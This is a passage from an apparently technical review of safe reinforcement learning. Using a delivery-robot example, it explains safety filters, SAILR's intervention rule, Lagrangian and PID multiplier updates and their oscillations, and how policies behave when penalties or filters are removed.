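The matching returns at α = 10 show that the policy had learned to fly on its own, but the return doesn't include violations. The policies trained without a filter got higher returns with it off, presumably because they could follow the figure-eight outside the permitted area. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues counted violations separately, every policy broke the limits without the filter, though less often as the penalty rose.

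They advise against removing the filter even from a policy that was penalized for its corrections. Their real drone flights used policies trained in a second simulation, where added noise made the filter less reliable. In that simulation, the share of training steps with a violation fell from 11.9% at α = 0.1 to 2.7% at α = 10. This is consistent with the idea that a larger penalty leads to safer proposals, though the results varied widely between runs.

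If the filter will stay on in deployment, a large penalty for blocked attempts may only hurt task performance. Raising α from 1 to 100 lowered the drone's filtered return from 214.1 to 202.4. *FAITH* leaves out the penalty for a similar reason, so that no safety term competes with the task. Oh and colleagues prove that a policy can ignore the filter in training without losing any long-run performance, as long as the filter is perfect. But *FAITH* uses a learned approximation of the filter, so its safety proof doesn't cover the system that runs. When a learned filter fails to block an unsafe action, a policy that was never penalized for proposing such actions has little restraint of its own.

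### SAILR's guarantee without intervention

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) presents SAILR, a method designed so that the policy can run alone after training. SAILR needs a backup policy that is safe from the usual starting states, such as one that brakes. For each proposed action, it estimates the risk that the robot eventually fails if it takes that action once and then hands over to the backup, and subtracts the risk that it fails if it hands over immediately. If the difference, called the advantage, exceeds a threshold η, the backup takes over.

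Suppose a car has a 2% risk of crashing if it brakes now and a 3% risk if it accelerates for one more step and then brakes. The advantage of accelerating is 1 percentage point, so SAILR's rule blocks it if η is zero and allows it if η is 2 points. If the car is skidding and has a 60% risk even with the brakes on, a 5% limit on total risk would forbid every action. SAILR's rule still permits any action that is no worse than braking, so the policy always has at least one allowed action.

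Wagener and colleagues train the policy on an altered version of the task, which they call a surrogate. An intervention ends the run with a penalty, and the policy gets no reward for what the backup does next. If the penalty is 1, the delivery robot gets −1 for proposing F, even if the backup then takes route A, which is worth 6 points.

Wagener and colleagues then bound how often the trained policy can fail without the intervention rule. Each intervention lowers the return in the surrogate task by at least the penalty p, compared with taking an allowed action. A policy whose return is within ε of the best possible can therefore trigger interventions with probability at most ε/p. Without the rule, every run is the same until the rule would first have intervened, so removing it raises the probability of failure by at most ε/p.

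Adding the risk that remains while the rule is on, with a penalty of 1, gives

probability of failure ≤ backup risk + (η + σ) / (1 − γ) + ε.

The backup risk is the estimated risk of using the backup from the start, and σ allows for errors in the risk estimates. Later failures count for less, as later rewards do. The proof assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that a failure ends the run with no further reward. The policy may also earn less than the best policy for the original task, by an amount that depends on how often the rule would interrupt that best policy. For instance, if the rule always blocks F, the delivery robot earns 1 point less per trip than it would under the best policy within its budget.

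The bound is too loose to certify the policies in the paper's experiments. The experiments used γ = 0.99, which multiplies η by 100. In one version η was 0.08, so that term alone is 8, although no probability can exceed 1. Keeping the last term small also requires a nearly optimal policy. With rewards of up to 1 per step, the total return can reach 100, and a policy just 1 point short of the best has ε = 1. The theorem is more useful for explaining which conditions matter than for predicting a failure rate.

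#### When every action leads to an intervention

The proof depends on the policy always having an allowed action. Wagener and colleagues show what can go wrong otherwise. In their example, a robot earns 1 point by moving to a state where every action triggers an intervention, and nothing by staying away. If the penalty is 1 and γ is 0.99, moving there is worth 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the best policy goes there and triggers the intervention, and it fails every time without the intervention rule.

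A larger penalty fixes this example, but a longer delay brings the problem back. With the same discount factor, a penalty of 10 that arrives 230 steps later is worth slightly less than 1 point now. For any fixed penalty, some task has a long enough delay to make the unsafe route worthwhile.

Something similar probably happened in Wagener and colleagues' experiments with the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that earned reward for speed but had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. They compared a simple intervention rule, which predicted the height after the next step, with one that planned 16 steps ahead. Under the simple rule, the policy never broke the limit in training but was consistently unsafe once the rule was removed. Policies trained with the planning rule were consistently safe without intervention. Their returns were comparable to those from the constrained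 method of Achiam and colleagues, and they had far fewer violations during training.

Wagener and colleagues suspect that the simple rule sometimes stepped in too late, when no allowed action remained. When they varied the penalty, the planning rule worked with any penalty above zero, but the simple rule needed a fairly large one before the policy learned to be safe. This matches the arithmetic for the delivery robot. A tiny penalty is enough if the policy still has a safe alternative when it chooses, but if it collects the reward before it is penalized, the penalty must outweigh the reward. Under both rules, larger penalties made the policies safer and lowered their returns.

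In the experiments that removed the filter or intervention rule, the restraint that lasted came mainly from the penalty for blocked attempts. Blocking made training safer and could make a smaller penalty sufficient, but it taught little restraint by itself. The researchers set their penalties by hand, and some were too low. A Lagrangian method instead adjusts the penalty during training, so its policies depend on how the penalty changes as well as where it settles.

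## How a learned multiplier puts a price on violations

Lagrangian methods work out the penalty from the budget, so the designer doesn't have to guess how much reward a violation can bring. They put reward, cost and budget into one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d).

The term J_C(π) − d is the amount by which the policy exceeds its budget. Training maximizes L over policies and minimizes it over multipliers λ ≥ 0. If a policy is over budget, raising λ lowers L without limit, so that policy can't be the solution. If it is within budget, L is smallest at λ = 0 (or at every λ, if the policy is exactly on budget), where it equals the reward. Choosing the policy that maximizes this minimum is therefore equivalent to solving the original constrained problem.

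In practice, the program alternates between two steps. The policy step improves π on reward minus λ times cost, using an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. The multiplier step is

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C(π) − d)),

where η is a step size. L changes with λ at the rate −(J_C − d), so a step that lowers L raises λ when the policy is over budget and lowers λ when it is under. The maximum with 0 stops λ from becoming negative, which would pay the policy for violations.

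### One score for reward and cost

PPO-Lagrangian, a common version, applies this to PPO. PPO trains on advantages, which estimate how much better an action turned out than the policy's average in that state. The Lagrangian version estimates one advantage for reward and another for cost, then merges them:

A_mix = (A_R − λ A_C) / (1 + λ).

OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement-learning algorithms, updates the multiplier λ from the average cost of an episode. It then trains the policy on the reward advantage minus λ times the cost advantage, all divided by 1 + λ. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods* uses the same formula. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explain in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that without the division, a large λ can change the network's weights too much in one update and destabilize learning. With several constraints, each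 cost has its own multiplier, and *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts all the weighted cost advantages from the reward advantage.

Suppose the delivery robot takes F and A equally often. It averages 8 points and 0.5 crossings, so F has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 0.5. At λ = 3, the merged score for F is (2 − 1.5) / 4 = 0.125, so training makes F more likely. At λ = 5, the score is (2 − 2.5) / 6, or about −0.08, so training makes F less likely.

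A harmless route worth 7 points would also score 0.125 at λ = 3. Its reward advantage is −1 and its cost advantage is −0.5, which gives (−1 + 1.5) / 4. The two scores would have the same effect on the policy, although only one of the routes crosses the forbidden zone. *SoNIC* (2024), a method for robots that move among pedestrians, notes that the budget term in the Lagrangian is a constant, so its advantage is always zero. The budget therefore doesn't appear in the score and affects the policy only through λ.

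Stooke and colleagues estimate reward and cost with separate value functions because λ can change quickly. But the policy doesn't need the cost estimate to choose actions, so a developer can deploy it without that estimate. The merged score doesn't distinguish between F being forbidden and F yielding little reward. The network may still represent F internally, since the zone's location helps predict the score, but the training objective doesn't require it to represent the rule separately.

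### The delivery robot's price cycle

With F worth 10 − λ and A worth 6, F is the better route exactly when λ is below 4. Suppose each policy step finds the best route at the current price, with ties going to A, and η is 1. A round in which the robot takes F raises λ by 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and a round in which it takes A lowers λ by 0.25. The multiplier ends up in a cycle of four rounds:

| λ | Best route | Crossings per trip | Next λ |
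|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | A | 0 | 4.25 |
| 4.25 | A | 0 | 4.0 |
| 4.0 | A (tie) | 0 | 3.75 |
| 3.75 | F | 1 | 4.5 |

Over the cycle, the robot averages 0.25 crossings and 7 points per trip, which is the best result its budget allows. But none of the four policies achieves this average on its own, because three never cross the zone and the other always does. A developer who stops training after a randomly chosen round has a one in four chance of deploying the policy that crosses on every trip.

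A smaller η keeps λ closer to 4, but the policy still switches between the two routes. Updating the policy gradually doesn't reliably solve the problem either. With gradual updates, the robot's probability of taking F falls whenever λ is above 4, and λ rises until that probability drops below 25%. When the probability falls to 25%, the correct value, λ is at its peak, so the probability keeps falling.

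### The right price and the wrong policy

The cycle's average is optimal because of a property called strong duality. For the robot, the highest L that any policy can reach is 10 − 0.75λ when λ is below 4 and 6 + 0.25λ when it is above. Its minimum over λ is 7, at λ = 4, which equals the best return within the budget. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that these two values are always equal in a constrained MDP if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly under the budget.

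Their proof works with the share of (discounted) time a policy spends on each action in each state. For any weighted average of two policies' time shares, some third policy has exactly those shares, and its reward and cost are the same weighted averages of theirs. The best achievable reward, plotted against the budget, therefore never curves upward. The robot's best reward is 6 + 4d until the budget d reaches 1, and 10 after that. While d is below 1, the slope is 4, and this is the price, the reward the robot would gain per extra unit of budget.

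The required multiplier is 4 for every budget between 0 and 1. A robot with a budget of 0.1 crossings and one with a budget of 0.9 need the same multiplier but very different policies, so the multiplier alone can't determine how often a robot should cross.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the correct multipliers don't determine the policy. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third place, which it must cross to get from one region to the other. Choosing between its two available moves with equal probability is optimal. In the Lagrangian, the agent earns 1 point for each step in the third place and a region's multiplier for each step in that region. If either multiplier is above 1, the agent settles permanently in the region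 with the higher one. If both are below 1, it spends half its time in the third place, which leaves too little for the two regions. If both are exactly 1, the correct value, every policy earns the same, including one that never visits one of the regions.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that an optimal constrained policy always maximizes the penalized reward when the multiplier is optimal, but other policies can maximize it too. Any unconstrained MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, so when a constrained problem requires randomness, at least two policies must tie at the optimal multiplier. The researchers expect such problems to be common.

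Strong duality can also fail. If the robot could use only deterministic policies, its best permitted return would be 6, but the minimum of the dual function would still be 7, leaving a gap of 1. Neural networks can usually represent random choices, and Paternain and colleagues bound the gap by a multiple of the network's approximation error. With γ = 0.99, rewards and costs of at most 1 per step and a multiplier of 4, an error of 0.01 gives a bound of 5 points, out of a maximum return of 100. They caution that many networks output only the mean and sometimes the variance of an action, so they can't approximate every random policy. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows with a counterexample that the gap can also be nonzero when the transition probabilities are uncertain.

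Paternain and colleagues tested their theory on a grid where the shortest path to a goal crossed an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. When the program found the exact best path for each multiplier value, the duality gap practically vanished, and the agent learned to take the safe bridge. But always taking the safe bridge is nearly optimal when the agent may cross the unsafe one with only 1% probability, so the experiment doesn't test whether the method can find a policy that must use both routes often.

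### Averages and final policies

Standard Lagrangian theory guarantees average-iterate convergence, meaning that the average of all the policies produced during training approaches the optimum. Last-iterate convergence is the stronger property that the current policy approaches the optimum.

The delivery robot could use the average by saving the four policies from its cycle and picking one at random for each trip. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider storing all the policies impractical for a long training run with large networks. Averaging the networks' weights doesn't give the same result. Suppose, leaving B aside, that the policy that takes F has logits of 5 for F and −5 for A, and the other three have the reverse. The average logits are −2.5 for F and 2.5 for A, which give F a probability of 0.7% instead of 25%.

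Averaging results over separate training runs can also hide the problem. If a quarter of the robot's runs end with a policy that always crosses and the rest with one that never does, the mean is exactly on budget. In *ReLOAD*, a simulated walker with a height limit looked stable when results were averaged over several runs, but within a single run it alternated between walking normally, above the limit, and lying on the ground.

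*ReLOAD* changes the updates so that the final policy can converge. It replaces each gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. For the robot, the multiplier step becomes

λ ← max(0, λ + η (2 J_C(now) − J_C(before) − d)).

If crossings are falling quickly, this step extrapolates the fall and stops raising λ sooner. The policy update needs the same correction, since *ReLOAD* proves that correcting only one of the two updates doesn't guarantee convergence. For a neural policy, computing the correction requires a copy of the previous value network to compare old and new estimates on the same data.

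This is consistent with the point about fixed multipliers, because at λ = 4 every mixture of F and A gives the robot the same penalized reward. Only the mixture with 25% F keeps the multiplier at 4, since a larger share of F would raise it and a smaller share would lower it. *ReLOAD* learns the policy and the multiplier together, so it can settle on that mixture. If the multiplier were fixed at 4 from the start, nothing in the algorithm's objective would favor that mixture over the others.

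In the game Catch, the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball but may spend only a limited time on the left side of the screen. Policies from the standard method either caught balls on the left and stayed there too long, or ignored those balls. *ReLOAD* produced a single policy that waited on the right until the last moment, so it could catch the ball and stay within the limit. On five simulated control tasks chosen because they cause oscillation, *ReLOAD* scored higher than both the standard Lagrangian method and training with the multiplier fixed at the average learned in earlier runs. The score was task reward minus a penalty for exceeding the limit. The convergence proof covers a version that works directly with the share of time spent on each action, so the evidence for neural networks is experimental.

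*ReLOAD* also notes that an established benchmark, the Real-World RL Suite, used limits extreme enough to avoid oscillation. A Lagrangian method can look reliable on such tasks and still fail on a budget that requires a compromise.

### Making the price an input

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept that the policy will keep switching and make the multiplier λ one of its inputs. During training, they sample many values of λ instead of running the multiplier step, and the policy learns the best behavior for each value. After training, the policy's weights stay fixed while the multiplier step runs and supplies the current value of λ.

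The delivery robot would learn to take F when its price input, λ, is below 4 and A otherwise. If λ starts at 0, η is 1 and λ is updated once per trip, the robot crosses the zone on its first six trips and then on every fourth trip. λ equals the number of crossings so far minus the number the budget allows. After 100 trips, the robot has crossed 29 times against an allowance of 25, so λ is 4. After 1,000 trips, it has crossed 254 times against an allowance of 250, and λ is again 4. As Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out, the multiplier acts as a memory of past violations in excess of the budget.

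They prove that this procedure meets the constraint with probability 1 in the long run, and that the average reward falls short of the optimum by at most ηB²/2, where B is the largest possible gap between a single step's cost and the budget. For the robot, B is 0.75, so the bound is about 0.28 points per trip. Reducing η to 0.1 tightens the bound to 0.03, but the robot then has to exceed its allowance by about 40 crossings before λ reaches 4, which a guarantee about the long-run average doesn't prevent.

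In one experiment, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 test runs, each lasting 200,000 steps, met all four requirements. Ordinary Lagrangian training can also meet a constraint on average if it continues during deployment, but the policy has to relearn its behavior every time the multiplier changes. In the example with two regions, a standard method took about 8,000 rounds to switch after the multiplier passed the threshold. A policy that takes the multiplier as an input switches at once.

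This method leaves part of the constraint outside the policy. The network learns how to respond to the multiplier, while ongoing updates to the multiplier keep the network's average behavior within the budget. If an operator fixes the robot's multiplier input at 3, the robot crosses on every trip. It would therefore fail a test of internalization that stops the updates while the multiplier is low, even though nothing ever blocks its actions.

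### A separate price for each state

A single multiplier applies the same penalty per unit of cost everywhere. Suppose crossing the zone saves the robot 4 points on ordinary trips and 20 on urgent ones, and the designer wants it never to cross. A penalty of 5 points per crossing deters it only on ordinary trips. A penalty of 21 deters it on both, but also raises the expected penalty for an ordinary route with a 10% chance of straying into the zone from 0.5 points to 2.1, which may push the robot onto a much longer route.

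Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, train a second network that outputs a Lagrange multiplier for each state. Their constraint applies to the future cost from each possible starting state, so low costs from one state can't offset violations from another. They argue that using the same multiplier for every state tends to make policies too cautious in safe states and too reckless in dangerous ones.

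When a network sets the multiplier for each state, training it with the usual multiplier update causes severe oscillation. Raising the multiplier in one state also raises it in similar states, including safe ones near a hazard. Once the policy stops visiting a dangerous state, further updates can erase the multiplier the network learned for it.

Zhang and colleagues add a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian, which makes the price respond immediately. If V(x) is the amount by which future cost from state x exceeds its limit, the policy faces an effective price of

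max(0, λ(x) + ρ V(x)),

where ρ sets the strength of the penalty. Their program then trains the multiplier network to output this same number, as in ordinary supervised learning. It raises ρ by 1% at a time while violations remain too large, up to a maximum of 5.

The delivery robot's single budget shows why the same penalty helps. With ρ = 1 and λ = 3.75, the robot does best by taking F half the time, because the effective penalty per crossing is then 3.75 + 0.25 = 4. The multiplier rises to 4, where the best policy takes F a quarter of the time, and both the multiplier and the policy stay there. The quadratic term breaks the tie between mixtures because the penalty for each crossing grows with the policy's average number of crossings.

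The team tested the method on eight simulated tasks, in which robots had to reach goals, press buttons, circle an area or run fast without breaking safety limits. They compared it with seven others, including single-multiplier, state-wise and PID versions, and trained each method five times per task. Averaged over the tasks, their method had the best combination of return and cost. On the harder button tasks, the others either violated the limits badly or became so cautious that they performed poorly. Replacing the supervised training with the usual multiplier step brought back much of the oscillation. The tests allowed a small expected future cost of 0.1, so the results don't show perfect safety.

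The learned multipliers also made physical sense. Around obstacles, they rose with the robot's speed, since a faster robot needs more room to brake. Inside an obstacle, they fell as speed increased, because a faster robot leaves sooner. They remained sensible even at extreme speeds that were rare in training, while an earlier state-wise method marked almost the whole area as dangerous. This is good evidence that the multiplier network represents risk, but only indirect evidence about the policy, which is a separate network and doesn't receive the multiplier as an input.

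The convergence proof assumes that function approximation is exact and that return and cost are bowl-shaped functions of the policy, so the search can't get stuck at a merely local optimum. Neural policies generally don't meet these conditions, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the proof.

### Very high prices and hard rules

For the delivery robot, any fixed multiplier λ above 4 gives the same optimal policy as a ban on F. At λ = 100, F has a value of −90, and training lowers its logit, whereas a mask would leave the logit unchanged. A large multiplier can therefore teach more avoidance than a mask.

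The multiplier penalizes expected cost, so the policy can still accept a small risk in exchange for reward. At λ = 100, a shortcut that gains 4 points is worthwhile if its chance of crossing the zone is below 4%. If it gains 8 points, the limit rises to 8%. A shield with a risk threshold also permits some risk, but the threshold doesn't depend on how much reward the action would bring.

The penalty also has no effect until the policy has learned from it. A robot that starts with equal probabilities for its three routes will take F on about a third of its first trips, whether λ is 5 or 5,000. Even after training, a softmax policy gives F a probability above zero.

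A large λ can also interfere with learning the task. Suppose the inexperienced robot strays into the zone on 10% of its attempts at route A. At λ = 5, attempting A earns 5.5 points on average, so the robot keeps practicing. At λ = 100, the average is −4, so the robot does better by staying at the depot, which earns 0. It then never gets the practice that would make A safe. The penalty-trained policies that learned to avoid illegal moves in µRTS but did little else may have had a similar problem.

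The merged score also makes the difference between permitted routes A and B matter less in training as λ grows. If the robot chooses between them equally often, A has a reward advantage of 1.5. Dividing by 1 + λ reduces this to 0.3 at λ = 4 and 0.015 at λ = 100. Some optimizers rescale small gradients and would undo part of this effect, but occasional crossings would still produce far larger scores and could obscure what the robot learns about A and B.

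OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* warns that a large starting value or learning rate for λ can lead to low reward, while small ones can lead to violations. SafePO's example starts λ at 0.001. Starting this low means a policy can learn the task before the penalty for violations grows large, but it will also commit more violations early in training.

*Saute RL* (2022) comes closer to a hard rule by adding the remaining safety budget to the policy's inputs. In its idealized form, the reward becomes minus infinity once the budget runs out. On a task where a simulated car drives to goals among hazards, its average safety cost during training was 0.22, compared with 16.65 for a standard Lagrangian method. Its task performance was about the same, so a severe penalty doesn't always reduce reward. At least 99% of its episodes had no safety cost, so the few that had any must have averaged at least 22.

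The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the severe penalty from the effect of giving the policy its remaining budget as an input. That input lets the policy take fewer risks as the budget runs low, whereas an ordinary Lagrangian policy has no direct record of how much it has used. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) keeps a similar record but replaces the infinite penalty with a bounded one, which makes it possible to prove limits on lost reward and violations during learning.

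An infinite penalty also stops being useful when every action carries some risk. If a drone in gusty wind could hit a wall whatever it does, every policy has an expected score of minus infinity, whether its risk of a collision is 1% or 50%. A finite penalty still favors the safer action. Hard methods can also be too restrictive. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports that confining a diffusion-based policy to an estimated safe set often produced both low costs and low rewards.

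## What happens when the price, the reward or the budget changes

A Lagrange multiplier suits the rewards, costs and budget that produced it. If one of these changes later, the effect depends on whether the policy is still training and on what it takes as input. A frozen policy that doesn't observe the multiplier can't react to a new one. If the delivery robot takes F on a quarter of its trips when training stops, it will keep doing so whether the operator sets λ to 0 or to 100.

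If training continues, the value of λ matters. Suppose F's reward rises from 10 to 12 while λ stays at 4. F is now worth 8 points after the penalty and A is worth 6, so training makes the robot choose F on every trip, and F remains the better choice until λ passes 6. Yet with a budget of 0.25 crossings per trip, the best permitted policy is still to take F a quarter of the time and A otherwise. The λ that supports this policy has risen from 4 to 6.

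If the multiplier λ keeps updating, it will reach the new required value. With a step size of η = 1, taking F for three rounds raises λ from 4 to 6.25, which makes A the better route again.

| Change | Frozen policy | Training continues, λ fixed | Training continues, λ updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| F's reward rises to 12 | F on 25% of trips | F on every trip | over budget at first, then 25% on average |
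| Operator lowers λ from 4 to 3 | F on 25% of trips | F on every trip | over budget at first, then 25% on average |
| Budget falls from 0.25 to 0.1 | F on 25% of trips | no pressure to change | 10% on average |

The table follows from the form of the objective, assuming training finds the best route at each price. The tighter budget has no effect when λ is fixed because the budget affects the policy only through λ.

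### Return and cost at 25 prices

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of the Lagrange multiplier λ in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO policies at 25 fixed values of λ on each of four navigation tasks (Circle, Goal, Button and Push), with a cost limit of 25 per episode. They trained each policy for 10 million steps and averaged the curves over ten random seeds.

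Return and cost were both very sensitive to λ. The λ at which cost met the limit rose with difficulty from Circle to Goal to Button, then dropped for Push, the hardest task. As λ increased beyond that point, return kept falling. Spoor and colleagues found no general rule for choosing λ in advance.

They also found that return rose almost linearly with the cost the limit allowed. The robot's best return, 6 + 4d, is also linear in d, which is why a single price separates always crossing from never crossing. This could also explain why results on the navigation tasks were sensitive to λ, since a small change in λ near the slope of the line would change the best policy a lot.

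Each point on these curves is a separate policy, so the curves show where training ends up with a given penalty multiplier, not how quickly an existing policy would change. A multiplier that updated during training matched the best fixed multiplier on Circle and Goal, and earned more reward on Button and Push. It started at 0.001, so the policy pursued reward first and reduced its violations later, whereas a fixed multiplier made learning more cautious from the start. The advantage on Push is less certain because training hadn't fully converged.

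### Why cost and price oscillate

The most direct evidence about a changing penalty comes from runs in which the Lagrange multiplier varies during training. Stooke and colleagues used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards. On a button task with a four-legged robot and a cost limit of 200, the cost and the multiplier rose and fell throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart.

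As with the delivery robot's gradual updates, the multiplier peaks just as cost gets back down to the limit, so cost keeps falling. The multiplier then falls too, and violations return. The budget allows cost to rise back to the limit, but cost repeatedly exceeded it. Within a single run, the avoidance that the network learned under a high multiplier evidently didn't last once the multiplier fell and training continued.

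A simplified model shows where the cycle comes from. Let x be the amount by which cost exceeds the budget, and suppose training reduces cost at a rate proportional to how far λ is above its correct value λ*. With a prime marking the rate of change,

x′ = −a(λ − λ*) and λ′ = K_I x, so x″ = −a K_I x.

Here a is how fast the policy responds, and K_I is the multiplier's step size. The equation is that of a pendulum without friction. Stooke and colleagues derive a more general version, in which the curvature of the reward and cost can add some friction.

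Their remedy borrows from PID control, a standard engineering method for holding a quantity such as a temperature at a target. The new multiplier is

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

Δ is the current excess over the budget, I is the running total of past excesses (never below zero), and ∂ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if cost fell. The K values set the strength of each term. Setting K_P and K_D to zero recovers the ordinary method.

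In the simplified model, the proportional term K_P Δ gives

x″ + a K_P x′ + a K_I x = 0,

where the middle term acts as friction. The price now starts to fall while cost is still coming down, instead of peaking as cost reaches the limit. The derivative term K_D ∂ raises the price when cost is climbing, even if it is still under the limit.

On the button task, ordinary multiplier updates caused oscillations at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200, and adding a proportional term damped them. Increasing the integral gain K_I alone also reduced the oscillations, but it lowered returns because the multiplier jumped between extremes. The proportional term kept returns high over a wide range of K_I values and reduced total violations on all four tasks in that comparison. Adding a derivative term prevented cost from overshooting the limit.

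Stooke and colleagues also tested what happens when all the rewards change scale. Multiplying the robot's rewards by 10 leaves its best policy the same but raises the correct λ from 4 to 40. On a simple navigation task, multiplying rewards by 0.1 or 10 changed the course of training dramatically. Learning became nearly identical across all the scales once they multiplied the cost gradient by the ratio

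β = ‖gradient of reward‖ / ‖gradient of cost‖.

If the robot chooses only between F and A, this ratio is the reward gained per crossing. If F's reward rose to 12, the ratio would rise from 4 to 6 and the correct λ would stay at 1. However, the experiment didn't test a change partway through training, because it compared separate runs with different reward scales.

### Later tests of PID control

Other researchers have had mixed results with PID control. Spoor and colleagues compared ordinary updates with one setting of the PID rule, without the derivative term. The table gives the best return within the cost limit and the share of steps over the limit, counted from when cost first reached it.

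| Task | Return, ordinary | Over limit, ordinary | Return, PID | Over limit, PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 46.99 | 44.7% | 47.82 | 17.3% |
| Goal | 18.76 | 47.3% | limit never reached | – |
| Button | 5.23 | 24.4% | 4.17 | 26.6% |
| Push | 3.04 | 20.8% | 3.63 | 2.2% |

Spoor and colleagues conclude that PID control shifts the stability problem to the choice of settings. Their own settings may explain some of the failures. They set K_P and K_I to 0.0001, so a policy that stayed 25 over the limit for 500 rounds would raise λ by only about 1.25. On Goal, most of the fixed values of λ they tested were above 4, which suggests that the correct value was much higher than 1.25. Stooke and colleagues used K_P values of 0.25 and 1. The two programs may scale costs differently, but if λ rose too slowly, that would explain why cost on Goal never fell to the limit.

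*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a newer benchmark, supports the original finding. Under PPO-Lagrangian, results tended to fall far above or far below the limit, while Achiam and colleagues' constrained method stayed closer to it. PID control made strongly unsafe results less common. The *Saute RL* experiments, however, showed no significant difference between PID and ordinary Lagrangian updates, even after considerable tuning. On the car task, the average cost during training was 13.72 with PID and 16.65 without it, but the worst 1% of results were worse with PID.

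Controller settings are harder to choose when there are several constraints at once. *LOCU* (2026), which proposes a method for such problems, found that PID control followed the limits fairly steadily only in a narrow range of settings, such as K_I = 0.001. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) aims to avoid retuning for every task by using a controller that estimates and corrects for disturbances during training.

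### Removing the penalty and continuing to train

If the operator sets λ to zero permanently and training continues, the objective contains no reason to avoid F, so the robot should eventually take it on every trip. How soon this happens depends on how often the robot still tries F.

A policy-gradient robot chooses between F and A, with the same step size of 0.1 as before. Without the penalty, F earns 4 points more than A, so the gap between their logits changes by an expected 0.8 × p(1 − p) per trip, where p is the probability of F. When F is rare, the robot seldom tries it and gets very little evidence that it is better.

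| Probability of F when the penalty ends | Trips until F exceeds 25% |
|---|---|
| 12% | about 8 |
| 1% | about 130 |
| 0.1% | about 1,260 |

The 12% figure matches the one for the robot whose mask was removed in the earlier example. A penalty can push F much lower than a mask does, so the penalized robot may take longer to exceed its budget after training resumes. Someone who stopped the test after 500 trips could easily conclude, wrongly, that the robot would always stay within its budget.

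Q-learning depends on exploration in the same way. At λ = 5, the robot values F at 5 points and A at 6. After the penalty ends, F yields 10, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the robot needs three tries of F to value it above A. It never makes those tries if it doesn't explore. If it picks one of the three routes at random on 3% of trips, they take about 300 trips.

*Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (De la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo, 2026) tests how Q-learning adapts to changed rewards, though without a cost term. An agent on a 9×9 grid had to reach a goal that switched between opposite corners every 300 episodes. An ordinary agent, whose exploration declined over time, needed about 256 episodes to adapt to the first switch and failed to adapt to the next two within 300 episodes. The paper's method, which explores again whenever it detects a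 change in reward, needed between 136 and 175 episodes.

Its detector can miss changes that keep rewards within the familiar range, as it did when traffic became lighter in the traffic-light simulation. Removing a penalty could be just as hard to detect. A robot that always takes A earns 6 points before and after the change, so its record doesn't show that F now earns more.

The incentive to resume violations can be large. On a task with a speed limit in *Safety-Gymnasium*, PPO-Lagrangian incurred 98% less safety cost than ordinary PPO and earned 45% less reward. If training resumed without the penalty, the policy could raise its reward by about 80% by matching ordinary PPO. The benchmark trained the two policies separately, so we can only predict from the objective whether the penalized policy would reach that level, and how fast.

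### Policies that take a budget as input

Some methods train one policy for many budgets by making the budget an input. The robot could then take F on 10% of trips when the input is 0.1 and on 50% when it is 0.5. A policy that takes the price as input instead can't do this unless a multiplier keeps updating, because the correct price is 4 for both budgets.

*Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) addresses budgets that the policy didn't train on. One of its comparison methods combines the policies trained for the two nearest budgets. This works for the delivery robot, because mixing its policies for budgets of 0.2 and 0.4 equally gives 30% F, the correct share for a budget of 0.3. Combining policies is less safe for continuous actions, because if one policy steers left around an obstacle and the other right, averaging their steering angles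 sends the robot straight into it.

Combining results from different budgets can hide whether cost follows the budget. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), a method that learns from a fixed dataset, divides cost by the budget and counts a result above 1 as unsafe, but its reported results combine three budgets. Suppose a robot ignores the budget it is given and always averages 0.15 crossings. For budgets of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, its normalized costs are 1.5, 0.6 and 0.3, which average 0.8. The robot would count as safe even though it exceeded the tightest budget by 50%. Separate results for each budget would reveal this.

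Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, report how often episodes went over the stated budget. They train a network to imitate a teacher, then run it on new tasks with its weights frozen. The network can still adapt because at every step it receives the remaining budget, a target return and the history so far.

One study compared teachers that always started with the largest budget against teachers whose budgets varied. In DarkRoom, a grid with a hidden goal and hidden obstacles, varied budgets reduced the share of episodes over budget by 8.5 percentage points and improved the return. Results on the other tasks were less consistent. On the task with a simple point robot, varied budgets nearly doubled the return but raised the cost.

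The next table gives the share of episodes over budget on four other tasks. CDT is an earlier method that also takes a target return and a budget as inputs. The middle column shows a separately trained version with a multiplier that updates during the test.

| Task | Budget as input | Budget input and test-time multiplier | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot navigation | 13.9% | 13.7% | 19.5% |
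| Car navigation | 20.7% | 16.4% | 27.0% |
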